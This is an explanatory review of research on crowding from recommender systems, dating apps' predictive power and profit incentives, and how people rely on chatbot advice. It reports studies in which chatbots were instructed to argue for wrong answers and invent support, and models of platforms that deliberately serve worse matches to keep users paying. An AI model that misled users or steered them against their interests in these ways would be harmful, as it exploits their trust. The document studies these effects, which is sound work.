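The same problem is worse for job vacancies, since most go to one person. Mashayekhi and Lijffijt point out in *ReCon* (2023) that recommending one vacancy to many people disappoints most of those who apply and may leave other vacancies unfilled. Many job recommenders still don't account for this. For example, the one in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker, which its designers acknowledge is a deliberate simplification.

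*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters across Denmark, in an experiment covering all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefit there on 17 March 2019. The researchers added a panel of advice to the public employment service's website, which these people had to log in to at least once a week.

Some job seekers saw how many vacancies there were nearby in the occupations they had listed. Others saw up to three alternative occupations, which the software chose from the five that unemployed people with the same background had most often moved into. A third group got both kinds of advice, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

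The researchers also varied the share of job seekers who received advice. It was zero in 10 municipalities, 60% in 44 and 90% in the other 44. Because people look for work in neighbouring towns, the analysis used the share of advised job seekers in each municipality and those bordering it.

Either kind of advice on its own raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year in areas where fewer than half of job seekers received advice. In areas where more than three-quarters received it, recipients did no better than the control group. If researchers had advised only a small number of people, they would have found a large benefit. The government would then have had a good reason to extend the advice to everyone, and doing so would have eliminated the benefit.

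Job application records suggest why. Where most people received advice, those who received it applied for occupations with more competition from other recipients. People without advice were not harmed, and may even have gained a little as competitors moved away from the jobs they wanted. Altmann and colleagues think this is probably a basic problem with tailored advice, because people with similar profiles get similar suggestions.

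Better-directed recommendations can avoid some of the waste. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the CoupLink trial, studied Timee, a Japanese app for single shifts in restaurants, shops and warehouses. Workers save the jobs they like, and the app notifies them when the employer posts a shift. The study found that recommending the jobs workers were most likely to save sent them towards popular jobs with few shifts on offer, while other employers couldn't fill theirs. In simulations, directing more recommendations to jobs with unfilled places raised the share of active job seekers who found work for a given date from 57.6% to 70.0%. In a month-long trial in one prefecture, with a neighbouring one for comparison, matches increased, but the share of places filled did not detectably change.

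Redirecting people works well when there is spare demand elsewhere, as there was for these shifts, but it can do much less when there are more applicants than jobs.

### The same career advice for millions

Nobody appears to have measured congestion caused by a chatbot's career advice. The Danish experiment is the closest evidence, and some of its findings should carry over. A chatbot with millions of users may give similar answers to people who describe similar situations, and each of them reads the answer as personal advice.

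Suppose 50,000 bookkeepers worried about their jobs ask a chatbot what to do next, and it tells them all to retrain for an occupation with 5,000 openings a year. The advice might be excellent for any one of them, but if they all follow it, nine out of ten won't get one of those openings in the first year. Giving them all the same advice would do little harm if the occupation had 50,000 openings.

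Chatbot advice may cause less crowding than there was in Denmark. The Danish panel chose from five alternatives for each occupation, whereas a chatbot can take account of someone's savings, health and family, and may word its suggestions differently each time. People also ask at different times and live in different places, and many will ignore the advice. Over several years, employers and colleges can respond to a rush of applicants, but they had little time to do so in the 12 months that Altmann and colleagues followed.

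A dating app or an employment service can at least count how often it has recommended each person or occupation. A chatbot that treats each conversation separately has no such count. Even a company that kept one would not know how many people had followed the advice or received the same advice from a rival's chatbot.

Some advice keeps its value when many people follow it, such as how to check a contract for unpaid overtime. But if every applicant gets help with a cover letter and the letters improve equally, the employer's ranking of the applicants may not change.

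A chatbot could spread people out by giving some of them their second-best option, as a dating app does when it limits exposure. That would be harder to defend in a conversation, because someone who asks for advice expects an answer chosen for their benefit and the real reasons for it. Telling people how crowded an occupation is would be more honest, but it wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The Danish job seekers who saw only the number of vacancies also lost their advantage once most of their neighbours had advice too.

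## What dating platforms can predict and what they earn from

Sharing out attention fairly helps people only if the app can predict to some degree who would suit whom. A platform might try to predict whether people in general will like someone, whether two particular people will like each other, or whether their relationship would last. Researchers have had some success predicting general popularity but almost none predicting attraction between two particular people who haven't met. They have hardly been able to test predictions of whether a relationship will last.

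### Predicting attraction before two people meet

*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) studied 350 American students who went to speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007. The students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values and looks, and about what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each had about a dozen four-minute dates and rated their desire for each person on a nine-point scale.

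The researchers split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + how much this person likes people in general + how much people in general like the partner + what is specific to the pair

Suppose the average rating overall is 5. Anna gives her dates 6 on average, and Ben gets 4 on average from his. From these averages, we would expect Anna to give Ben a 5. If she gives him an 8, the extra 3 points are specific to the two of them. Dating companies charge people to find this pair-specific appeal. In the study, pair-specific differences accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, more than either person's general tendencies did.

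The researchers then tried to predict each part from the questionnaires. They used random forests, which combine thousands of decision trees and can find complicated interactions, such as extraversion appealing mainly to people with low self-esteem.

| What the software tried to predict | Variation explained | Correlation when trained on 2005 and tested on 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| How much someone likes others in general | 5% to 18% | 0.19 |
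| How much others like someone in general | 18% to 27% | 0.26 |
| A man's particular attraction to a woman | −4.6% to −0.2% | −0.06 |
| A woman's particular attraction to a man | −2.7% to 1.3% | 0.02 |

A negative figure means the software did worse than guessing the average for every pair. The method seems sound, because it explained 16% to 29% of pair-specific attraction when it had people's impressions from after the date. That is a fairly easy test, though, since the best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is nearly the same as attraction.

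The students were all about the same age and went to the same kind of events. In a more varied group, software could probably predict that most 20-year-olds would rather date each other than a 40-year-old. Joel and colleagues also acknowledge that attraction may depend on many tiny effects, which would take many thousands of participants to detect.

Apps also have the advantage of recording behaviour. Better estimates of individual taste helped Rios and colleagues' algorithm to produce more matches. But a like is a reaction to a profile, and mostly to the photograph. Rudder (2014), a founder of the dating site OkCupid, reports in the post *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that the site hid the text of some profiles and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of what people thought of each other. On OkCupid's blind-date app, however, a partner's looks made little difference to how much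 people enjoyed the date. People who sign up for blind dates may care less about looks, but the women who used the app were as judgemental as everyone else when they used the main site. An app could therefore become very good at predicting likes but remain poor at predicting whether people will enjoy a date.

Later research mostly supports the speed-dating result. In *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development*, Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2021) followed 208 single people for seven months and tracked their changing interest in 1,065 potential partners. The published version (2023) reports that people were not more interested in potential partners who fitted their stated ideals.

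Language models haven't overturned it either. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 964 dates from the 2007 events and asked it to predict whether each pair would exchange contact details, as 23% did. Its predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.12, compared with 0.13 for people who read the transcripts and 0.31 for people who watched videos. GPT-4 relied heavily on a positive tone, which had little to do with the outcome, and overlooked talk about money, which was one of the better signs that a date would fail.

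GPT-4's predictions added a little to what the daters' own ratings could predict. But the model was given the daters' conversations, which no app has when it decides whom to recommend. The test also didn't separate attraction specific to a pair from general popularity, so some of the small correlation may only reflect that some students were more charming than others.

### Whether a relationship will last

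A partner's traits seem to matter less as two people get to know each other. *How Do People Feel About Mates?* (Eastwick and Joel, 2025) reports that people's traits explain about 20% of how others feel about them at first, but only about 5% of how their partners feel in established relationships. The 5% figure comes from *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and Allison, 2020), which combined 43 studies of couples. Looks lose importance even sooner. Their correlation with romantic interest is 0.37 at first meetings and about 0.03 among people who are getting to know each other but aren't yet together.

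Eastwick and Joel think that couples create much of their compatibility through shared experiences, habits and ways of seeing things. If so, part of a couple's compatibility doesn't exist yet when a platform tries to predict it.

To test a forecast of lasting love, researchers would have to question people before they met and then follow the couples for years. In 2017, Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had done this. Such a study would be very difficult because at most about 1% of pairs of strangers start dating. A study of 10,000 pairs would yield at most about 100 couples, and many of those would soon break up.

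### Telling bad matches they were good

OkCupid's own forecast was a "match percentage". Members answered questions, said which answers they wanted from a partner, and chose how much each question mattered, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory". If Ben's answers earned 90% of the points Anna had assigned, and Anna's earned 40% of the points Ben had assigned, their match percentage was the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 60%. OkCupid lowered this figure if they had answered few of the same questions.

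Rudder's post says OkCupid tested whether this number worked only because people believed it. The site took pairs with a true match of 30% and told some of them it was 90%. The figures below come from OkCupid's charts, as reported by Malysz (2016) in *OKCupid*, except for the last column, which multiplies the two before it.

| Score shown to pairs with a true match of 30% | Chance of a first message | Chance that it led to at least four messages | Conversations per 1,000 pairs |
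|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.2% | about 10% | about 14 |
| 90% | 16.9% | 17% | about 29 |

The false score made people only slightly more likely to send a first message, but it roughly doubled the number of conversations. It acted like the recommendation bonus in the choice model, and it still influenced people after the first message, when they could judge each other for themselves.

This makes it hard to check a score that users can see. Suppose OkCupid had assigned its percentages at random. If everyone responded as these pairs did, pairs given 90% would have had twice as many conversations as pairs given 30%, and from the company's records the random scores would have seemed to predict compatibility. Rudder says the real match percentage was correlated with the length of conversations and with exchanges of contact details. Those correlations are weak evidence for the algorithm, because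 displaying the score would have produced some of them anyway.

A company can solve this problem by hiding the score or by showing users a different score from the one it calculated. OkCupid did the latter with pairs whose true match scores were 30%, 60% and 90%, showing them scores that were wrong two-thirds of the time, according to The Society Pages' *Does homogamy matter* (2014). Pairs did best when they were shown a high score that was true. Rudder concluded that a false high score worked about as well as a true high score that the site had hidden, so the algorithm's scores did contain some information.

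This doesn't contradict the speed-dating study, because OkCupid's members were more varied than a group of students and the outcome measured was an online conversation. Rudder gives no sample sizes or margins of error. One user objected in the comments that four messages may only show that people trusted the site enough to give each other a chance. She had spent hours on dull dates with matches above 90%, hoping they would improve.

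### Experimenting without asking

The users didn't know about the experiment until it was over, when OkCupid told them their correct percentages. The site had 30 million members at the time. Mangalindan (2014) reported in *OKCupid* that the site announced the experiment a few weeks after Facebook revealed that it had altered the news feeds of more than 600,000 people without their explicit consent.

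Rudder defended this by saying that every website experiments on its users, and that most ideas are bad and companies need some way to find out which. That argument is reasonable for a test of two page layouts, or even two ranking algorithms, when nobody knows which is better. But OkCupid gave people information it believed to be false, and they used it to decide whom to talk to.

The site could have tested its algorithm by hiding the score from some users. It needed false scores only to measure the power of suggestion, and for that it could have asked for volunteers who agreed to see an occasional false score. Correcting the scores afterwards was better than nothing, but it came late for well-matched people who had seen a low score and moved on.

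### A lasting match loses two customers

Suppose two people each pay a dating app $20 a month and would stay for another six months if they didn't find anyone. If the app introduces them to each other and they fall in love, it loses $240.

*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) models this conflict. A user gets a match of quality u, between 0 and 1, and then returns to the platform with probability q(u). Nobody returns after a worthless match, because the service seems useless, or after a perfect one, because they no longer need it. One possible formula is q(u) = u(1 − u). Users then return 9% of the time after a match of quality 0.9 and 25% of the time, the maximum, after a match of quality 0.5. A platform that wants people to return will therefore aim for mediocre matches.

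The researchers prove that, with this formula, users get at least 18% of the benefit that the best possible matching would give them, however many users there are. This guarantee still allows a platform to destroy up to 82% of the benefit.

They also ran an experiment with 287 people recruited online, who played a game about mining planets that worked like slot machines with different average payouts. In each of ten rounds, players could keep their planet, ask for another, or leave and collect 6 cents for every remaining round. One algorithm assigned planets to maximise the players' total winnings. The other learned from players' choices how to maximise requests for a new planet.

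The second algorithm got at least 50% more requests. Its players won less than they would have with random assignment, and as little as half of what they won with the first algorithm, but they were no more likely to quit. When good machines were scarce, players earned on average only as much as the payment they could have taken for leaving at the start. The algorithm had no information about that payment, but it had learned from people's behaviour how little it could offer.

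Slot machines can't reject players, so the game leaves out the other person's choice in dating. The algorithm also had information on how well each machine would pay each player. Nobody has comparable information about couples who haven't met, and a platform can't hold back someone's ideal partner if it doesn't know who that is.

### Profiting from popularity

*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2024) describes a strategy that requires only the kind of prediction platforms are good at. In its model, everyone agrees on who is desirable, and each partner values a match at the product of the two people's desirability. A monopoly platform recommends one person to each user per period and earns money from a fee or advertising for as long as the user keeps searching.

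As a simplified example, suppose a woman of desirability 3 pays 1 per period. A man of desirability 3 is worth 9 to her and a man of desirability 1 is worth 3. If the platform introduced her to a man of desirability 3 immediately, it would earn 1. If it mostly shows her men of desirability 1 instead, she will keep rejecting them as long as she expects to wait no more than six periods for a man of desirability 3, because 9 − 6 is no worse than the 3 she could have now. The platform can therefore collect about 6 from her. The men she rejects also keep searching and paying.

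The total value also falls if people settle for the wrong partner. For example, two men and two women, with one person of high and one of low desirability on each side, get 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 if like pairs with like, but only 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 if they mix. Gieselmann finds that better data can leave users worse off, because the platform can judge more precisely how long each of them will put up with bad recommendations.

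A platform could in principle earn more by charging everyone a large fee at the start and matching them well. Gieselmann suggests two reasons why companies don't. Many people won't pay in advance but will tolerate advertisements. Also, people who overestimate their own desirability expect a short search, so they underestimate how much a monthly fee will cost them in total.

### Competition, reputation and new users

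Both models first assume a monopoly, which no dating app really has, since people also meet at work and through friends. Abeliuk and colleagues added competition by assuming that better matches make people more likely to return to the same platform when they want to date again. With q(u) = u(1 − u), the most profitable quality is 0.5 without competition. It rises to about 0.71 if users who have left for a rival have a 10% chance of coming back in each period, and to about 0.90 if that chance is 1%. The mining game had no rival platforms, so only the model supports this result. Competition is also weaker than you would expect from the number of apps, because Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and Match.com.

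Reputation could matter as much. The couple who cost the app $240 will tell their friends how they met, and if two of those friends each subscribe for six months, the app recovers that money. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", a slogan that could hurt it if its users never found partners. New customers also arrive constantly as people reach adulthood or break up. An app may gain little from delaying matches, because about 30% to 40% of young single people start a relationship within six months anyway.

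None of this establishes what real platforms do. Rios and colleagues worked with an American company on an algorithm that produced more matches, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep people apart. But more matches can mean more time on the app, and the study didn't measure relationships. Abeliuk and colleagues cite research in which couples who met online were less likely to marry than other couples, but slightly less likely to separate if they did marry. People who date online differ from those who don't, so neither finding is much evidence about the algorithms.

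### What the lawsuits were about

In February 2024, a group of users sued Match Group in California. They alleged that Tinder, Hinge and The League used game-like features to keep people paying, despite promising to help them find relationships. The company called the suit ridiculous. No lawsuit has come closer to the economists' theory, but an allegation of addictive design is not evidence that an app withheld good partners.

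The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued Match Group in 2019, alleging that Match.com had sold subscriptions using messages from accounts it suspected of fraud. A judge dismissed that claim in 2022. In August 2025, the company agreed to pay $14 million to settle the remaining claims, which concerned billing disputes, difficult cancellations and a misleading guarantee of free months for subscribers who didn't meet someone. There was no ruling on the quality of the site's recommendations.

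### AI matchmakers

Dating companies are now adding more AI to their recommendations. In September 2025, Meta announced an assistant for Facebook Dating that looks for people who fit a typed description, along with a feature that offers a surprise match each week. Tinder began testing Chemistry, which learns about members from their answers to questions and, if they allow it, from the photos on their phones. Neither announcement included evidence of better dates or longer relationships. Match Group reported that a new recommendation algorithm, launched on Hinge in March 2025, raised matches and exchanges of contact details by 15%. Exchanges of contact details are a better sign than likes, but they are still weak evidence of what happens when two people meet.

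A more ambitious idea is to simulate the first date with a language model. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) had a model play both people, based on their profiles, and then rate how well they got on. The researchers tested this on data from real speed dates, measuring how often the method ranked a pair who had matched above a pair who hadn't. Guessing would score 0.50. The simulated dates scored 0.60, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.61 with the same information.

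Shang and colleagues also simulated difficult moments in a marriage, such as conflicts over careers, to predict divorce. The simulation scored 0.92, but logistic regression scored a perfect 1.00, which suggests that the questionnaire data almost directly indicated which couples divorced.

They prove that such predictions would approach the best possible matching as the simulated people behaved more like the real ones. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide a relationship and that people respond to them consistently. It also requires the model to predict from a profile how someone would behave with a particular stranger. In the speed-dating study, more than a hundred questions per person were not enough for that.

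## How people weigh advice from algorithms

OkCupid's users acted on match scores even when the scores were false. Psychologists measure this kind of influence by asking someone for an estimate, giving them advice and then asking for a final estimate.

### Weight on advice

The standard measure is weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

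weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets. An adviser suggests 140, and she changes her guess to 120. Her weight on the advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

Moving halfway cut her error from 30 to 10 if the jar holds 130 sweets, but raised it from 5 to 15 if the jar holds 105. A high weight is therefore good only if the advice is better than her own judgement. She can't count the sweets, but she may know something about the adviser. If the two of them are equally good at guessing and make different mistakes, averaging their estimates cancels out some of the error, so 0.5 is a sensible weight. Most people give advice less weight than that, typically moving only 30% to 35% of the way towards it, according to Logg, Minson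 and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019).

Chatbots often give an answer that is simply right or wrong, so experiments with them usually count how often people adopt it. If a question has two possible answers and the adviser disagrees with her, there are four cases:

| | She follows the advice | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

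Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. How often people follow advice is a poor measure of appropriate reliance, because it includes good and bad advice alike. A common form of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports instead of checking. For example, a pilot may act on a false alarm or overlook a fault because no alarm sounded.

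Reliance also differs from trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about how to behave. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a donation experiment in which participants rated chatbot advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But their donation decisions did not differ by type of adviser, or from those of people who had received no advice.

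### Algorithm aversion

Statistical formulas have outperformed human forecasters in most comparisons since the 1950s, yet people often prefer the human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether this is because people see the formulas make mistakes. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. One group first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, along with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

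The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and the participants' by about 27. People who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to bet on it than people who had not, including those who had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 2.5 among people who had seen only its forecasts and 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

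The same thing happened when people chose between the model and another participant, and when the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. On that task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

Unrealistic expectations may partly explain why people turn away from a model after seeing it perform. In the largest airline experiment, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. These expectations don't explain all of the aversion, though. Among participants who still thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The aversion in that group was fairly mild, and most people still chose the model.

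*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) explores one remedy, which is to let people make small changes to an algorithm's forecasts. This can make them more willing to use the algorithm, but their changes may also make a good forecast worse.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. They asked 202 people to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. On average, participants moved their estimates 45% of the way toward the advice if they had read that it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they had read that it came from other people.

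The algorithm also had more influence when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 compared with 0.21) and how attractive someone would find a potential date (0.38 compared with 0.26). When the team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, on average they expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

These findings are mostly consistent. Logg and colleagues didn't tell participants about the algorithm's past mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who hadn't seen the model's mistakes also tended to have more confidence in it than in a human forecaster. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see errors.

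Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had no information about anyone's record. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgment.

The type of task may also matter. In earlier studies, people relied more on friends than on software to recommend books, films and jokes. Predicting which song will do well in the charts also involves taste, but the answer doesn't depend on one's own taste, so an algorithm may seem better suited to the task.

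People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received advice from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates, and others received one person's estimate. The ideal weight was close to 1 for the algorithm's advice and 0.5 for the person's, but participants gave the algorithm's only 0.34 and the person's only 0.24.

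Experts responded less to advice than ordinary participants did. A group of 70 national security professionals gave it little weight, whether it came from an algorithm or from people, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice. That comparison rests on only three forecasts, though, and one of them concerned an event that happened even though the advice had put its chance at 12%.

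### Why a better assistant can do more damage

These experiments mostly tested a single encounter, but someone may ask the same chatbot for advice every day. After a long run of good answers, it is natural to check less. In this invented example, a woman asks an assistant 100 questions in her first month and another 100 a year later, when the assistant has improved. She notices every error in the answers she checks.

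| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 4 |
| Share of answers she checks | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong answers she misses | 2 | 3.2 |
| Chance that she misses a given error | 20% | 80% |

The assistant makes fewer than half as many mistakes as before, but she misses more of them. She would have to keep checking at least half of the answers to miss no more mistakes than she did before.

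Checking less can still be sensible. If each check takes five minutes, then at the later error rate she spends 125 minutes checking for every mistake she finds. That would be a waste of time for restaurant opening hours but well worth it for the dose of a medicine, and the danger is that she stops checking doses too.

People who rely on AI advice may become worse at checking it. Research on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera, has reported that repeatedly relying on AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it, according to *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026).

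### Four right answers and then a wrong one

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's record of accuracy affects its influence. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the group, the chatbot was right about all, half or none of the first four questions, and it disagreed with every participant on the fifth.

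The first three experiments, with 671 students in total, differed in two main ways. In some, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was either one they had felt unsure about or one they had confidently got right. These are the shares who switched to the chatbot's answer on that question:

| Fifth question | Learned the correct answers | Chatbot had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
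|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that a chatbot's good record makes its errors more harmful. These participants had answered the fifth question correctly and were 95% sure on average. Two-thirds of them gave up the correct answer if the chatbot had been right four times before, compared with one-fifth if it had been wrong four times.

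People who never learned the correct answers relied about as much on a chatbot that had always been wrong as on one that had always been right (38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). In the second experiment, participants who never learned the answers still said that the worse chatbots had been wrong more often, but they were just as likely to follow those chatbots as the better ones.

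The evidence that good advice builds trust is weaker than the evidence that bad advice destroys it. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, a chatbot persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. After four right answers, it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. But more of its answers to the first question were true, which made them easier to argue for. A fairer comparison showed a rise from 74% to 90%, though in another reasonable comparison the difference was not statistically significant.

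People seem to start out trusting chatbots a great deal, and a good record may raise that trust a little further. It is plausible that people gradually stop checking a chatbot's answers, but these experiments did not observe this. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and five short conversations can't show what happens over a year.

The fourth experiment also included human advisers, who were other participants with the same instructions. They persuaded 51% of people after four right answers and 45% after two right and two wrong, so their record made little difference. The chatbot persuaded 90% and 55% in the same two cases. This resembles the earlier finding that people forgive human mistakes more readily than an algorithm's. But the human advisers often explained even correct answers badly, so people may not have given them credit for being right.

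### Wrong answers to trick questions

Shaw and Nave let people decide whether to consult a chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants tried to solve seven puzzles in which an obvious answer comes to mind but is wrong. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. The chatbot, ChatGPT, had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

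In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They then followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have thought of the same wrong answer themselves. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence of the harm. That fall is an average over all puzzles, including those for which people never opened the chat.

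Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate.

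### Which remedies improve reliance

A warning that makes people trust a chatbot less will prevent some mistakes and cause others. Suppose a woman and an adviser disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and the adviser is right on 80.

| How she responds | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 90% of all advice | 72 | 2 | 74 |
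| Follows 70% of all advice after a warning | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Follows 90% of good advice and 50% of bad | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The warning leaves her with fewer correct answers because it makes her equally wary of good and bad advice. If the adviser were right about only 20 of the questions, the same warning would raise her correct answers from 26 to 38. A remedy that works with any adviser has to help her tell good advice from bad.

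In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback combined with payment made people better at judging when to follow a chatbot. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right. They still accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% compared with 88%).

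Shaw and Nave can't tell how much of this was due to the money. Feedback probably has some effect without payment, because Jones and colleagues' students weren't paid for correct answers and still became warier of a chatbot that kept being wrong. But outside experiments, people seldom get quick feedback on advice. Someone who changes career on a chatbot's suggestion may wait years to find out how it went, and will never know how the old career would have gone.

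Explanations have a mixed effect. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some participants had a conversation with the chatbot, while others saw only a message stating its answer, with no reasons. On the fifth question, where the chatbot was always wrong, 42% of those who had a conversation switched to its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message. But conversation also seemed to help people judge the chatbot's answers to the earlier questions, among those who never learned the correct answers. When the chatbot disagreed with them, 81% of those who had a conversation accepted its true answers and 48% accepted its false ones. Of those who saw only the message, 25% accepted the true answers and 32% the false ones.

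Being able to question the chatbot therefore made people more likely to accept both true and false answers, especially true ones. The advantage of true answers depended on how much people already knew. When participants felt unsure of their own answer, the chatbot was about as persuasive whether it was right or wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that explanations can also increase reliance on AI without helping people and AI make better decisions together.

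The same paper reports that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a chatbot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes tests of this on medical questions, using wrong answers that began with either first-person or impersonal wording. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" will help people judge when to rely on a chatbot only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If a company adds it to every answer, it becomes a general warning. Links to sources may also help people spot a wrong answer, but they can raise trust even when the source barely supports the claim.

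Designers can also make people think before they see or accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it can reduce over-reliance, though it takes extra effort. It is unlikely to be enough by itself. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments had answered the questions and rated their confidence before talking to the chatbot, and many still gave up correct answers. People who were more confident in a correct answer were less likely to give it up. The researchers estimate from all four experiments that a chatbot arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, but 60% of those who were right and 90% confident.

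## Whether people act on chatbot advice about their lives

The experiments with quizzes and estimates measured how far people's answers moved towards advice right after they heard it. But advice about health, work or a relationship matters only if the person later acts on it. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, began a randomised trial to find out how often people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

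### One conversation and a follow-up

The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of British adults. Each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about their own situation. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o, at the time one of the most popular chatbot models. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed its advice and how they were feeling.

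The researchers varied GPT-4o's hidden instructions in three ways. They gave it minimal or detailed safety guidance, asked it for specific or general advice, and either showed it the participant's personal details or withheld them. Combining these choices produced eight versions, each used with about 250 people. Each setting applied to half of the people who received personal advice, so the researchers could test its effect by comparing two groups of roughly 1,000 people. A ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

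In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points (plausible range 10 to 22). People in the control group discussed their hobbies, but they also had advice to follow because GPT-4o made about four suggestions for every ten exchanges in those conversations.

Among people whose details GPT-4o received, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The details probably caused this gap, because the researchers chose at random whose details to share, but the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points. The instructions about safety and specific advice made no clear difference.

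People followed advice about health most often (73.0%), then advice about relationships, then advice about careers (64.8%). All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers must have calculated them on a different basis. The order makes sense because most people can change a health habit, such as their bedtime, more easily than their job.

### What people would have done anyway

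Participants reported their own behaviour, and nobody verified their reports. Some may have overstated how closely they followed the advice, either because they thought the researchers hoped to hear that they had followed it or because they misremembered.

People can truthfully say they followed advice that didn't change what they did. Suppose GPT-4o advises 100 people to see a doctor. Sixty would have gone anyway, and the advice persuades 16 of the other 40. Then 76 people followed the advice, but it changed what only 16 of them did. The control group doesn't solve this problem because its members received different advice about different things. A better comparison group would be people with the same problems and no chatbot, to see how many did what GPT-4o would have recommended.

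The 75.6% is also the share of participants who reported following advice, not the share of suggestions they followed. If someone receives ten suggestions and has a 13% chance of acting on each independently, the chance that they act on at least one is about 75%. A participant who ignored most of GPT-4o's suggestions might therefore still have reported following its advice. Participants were in fact more likely to report following it when more of GPT-4o's replies contained suggestions, though this is only a correlation.

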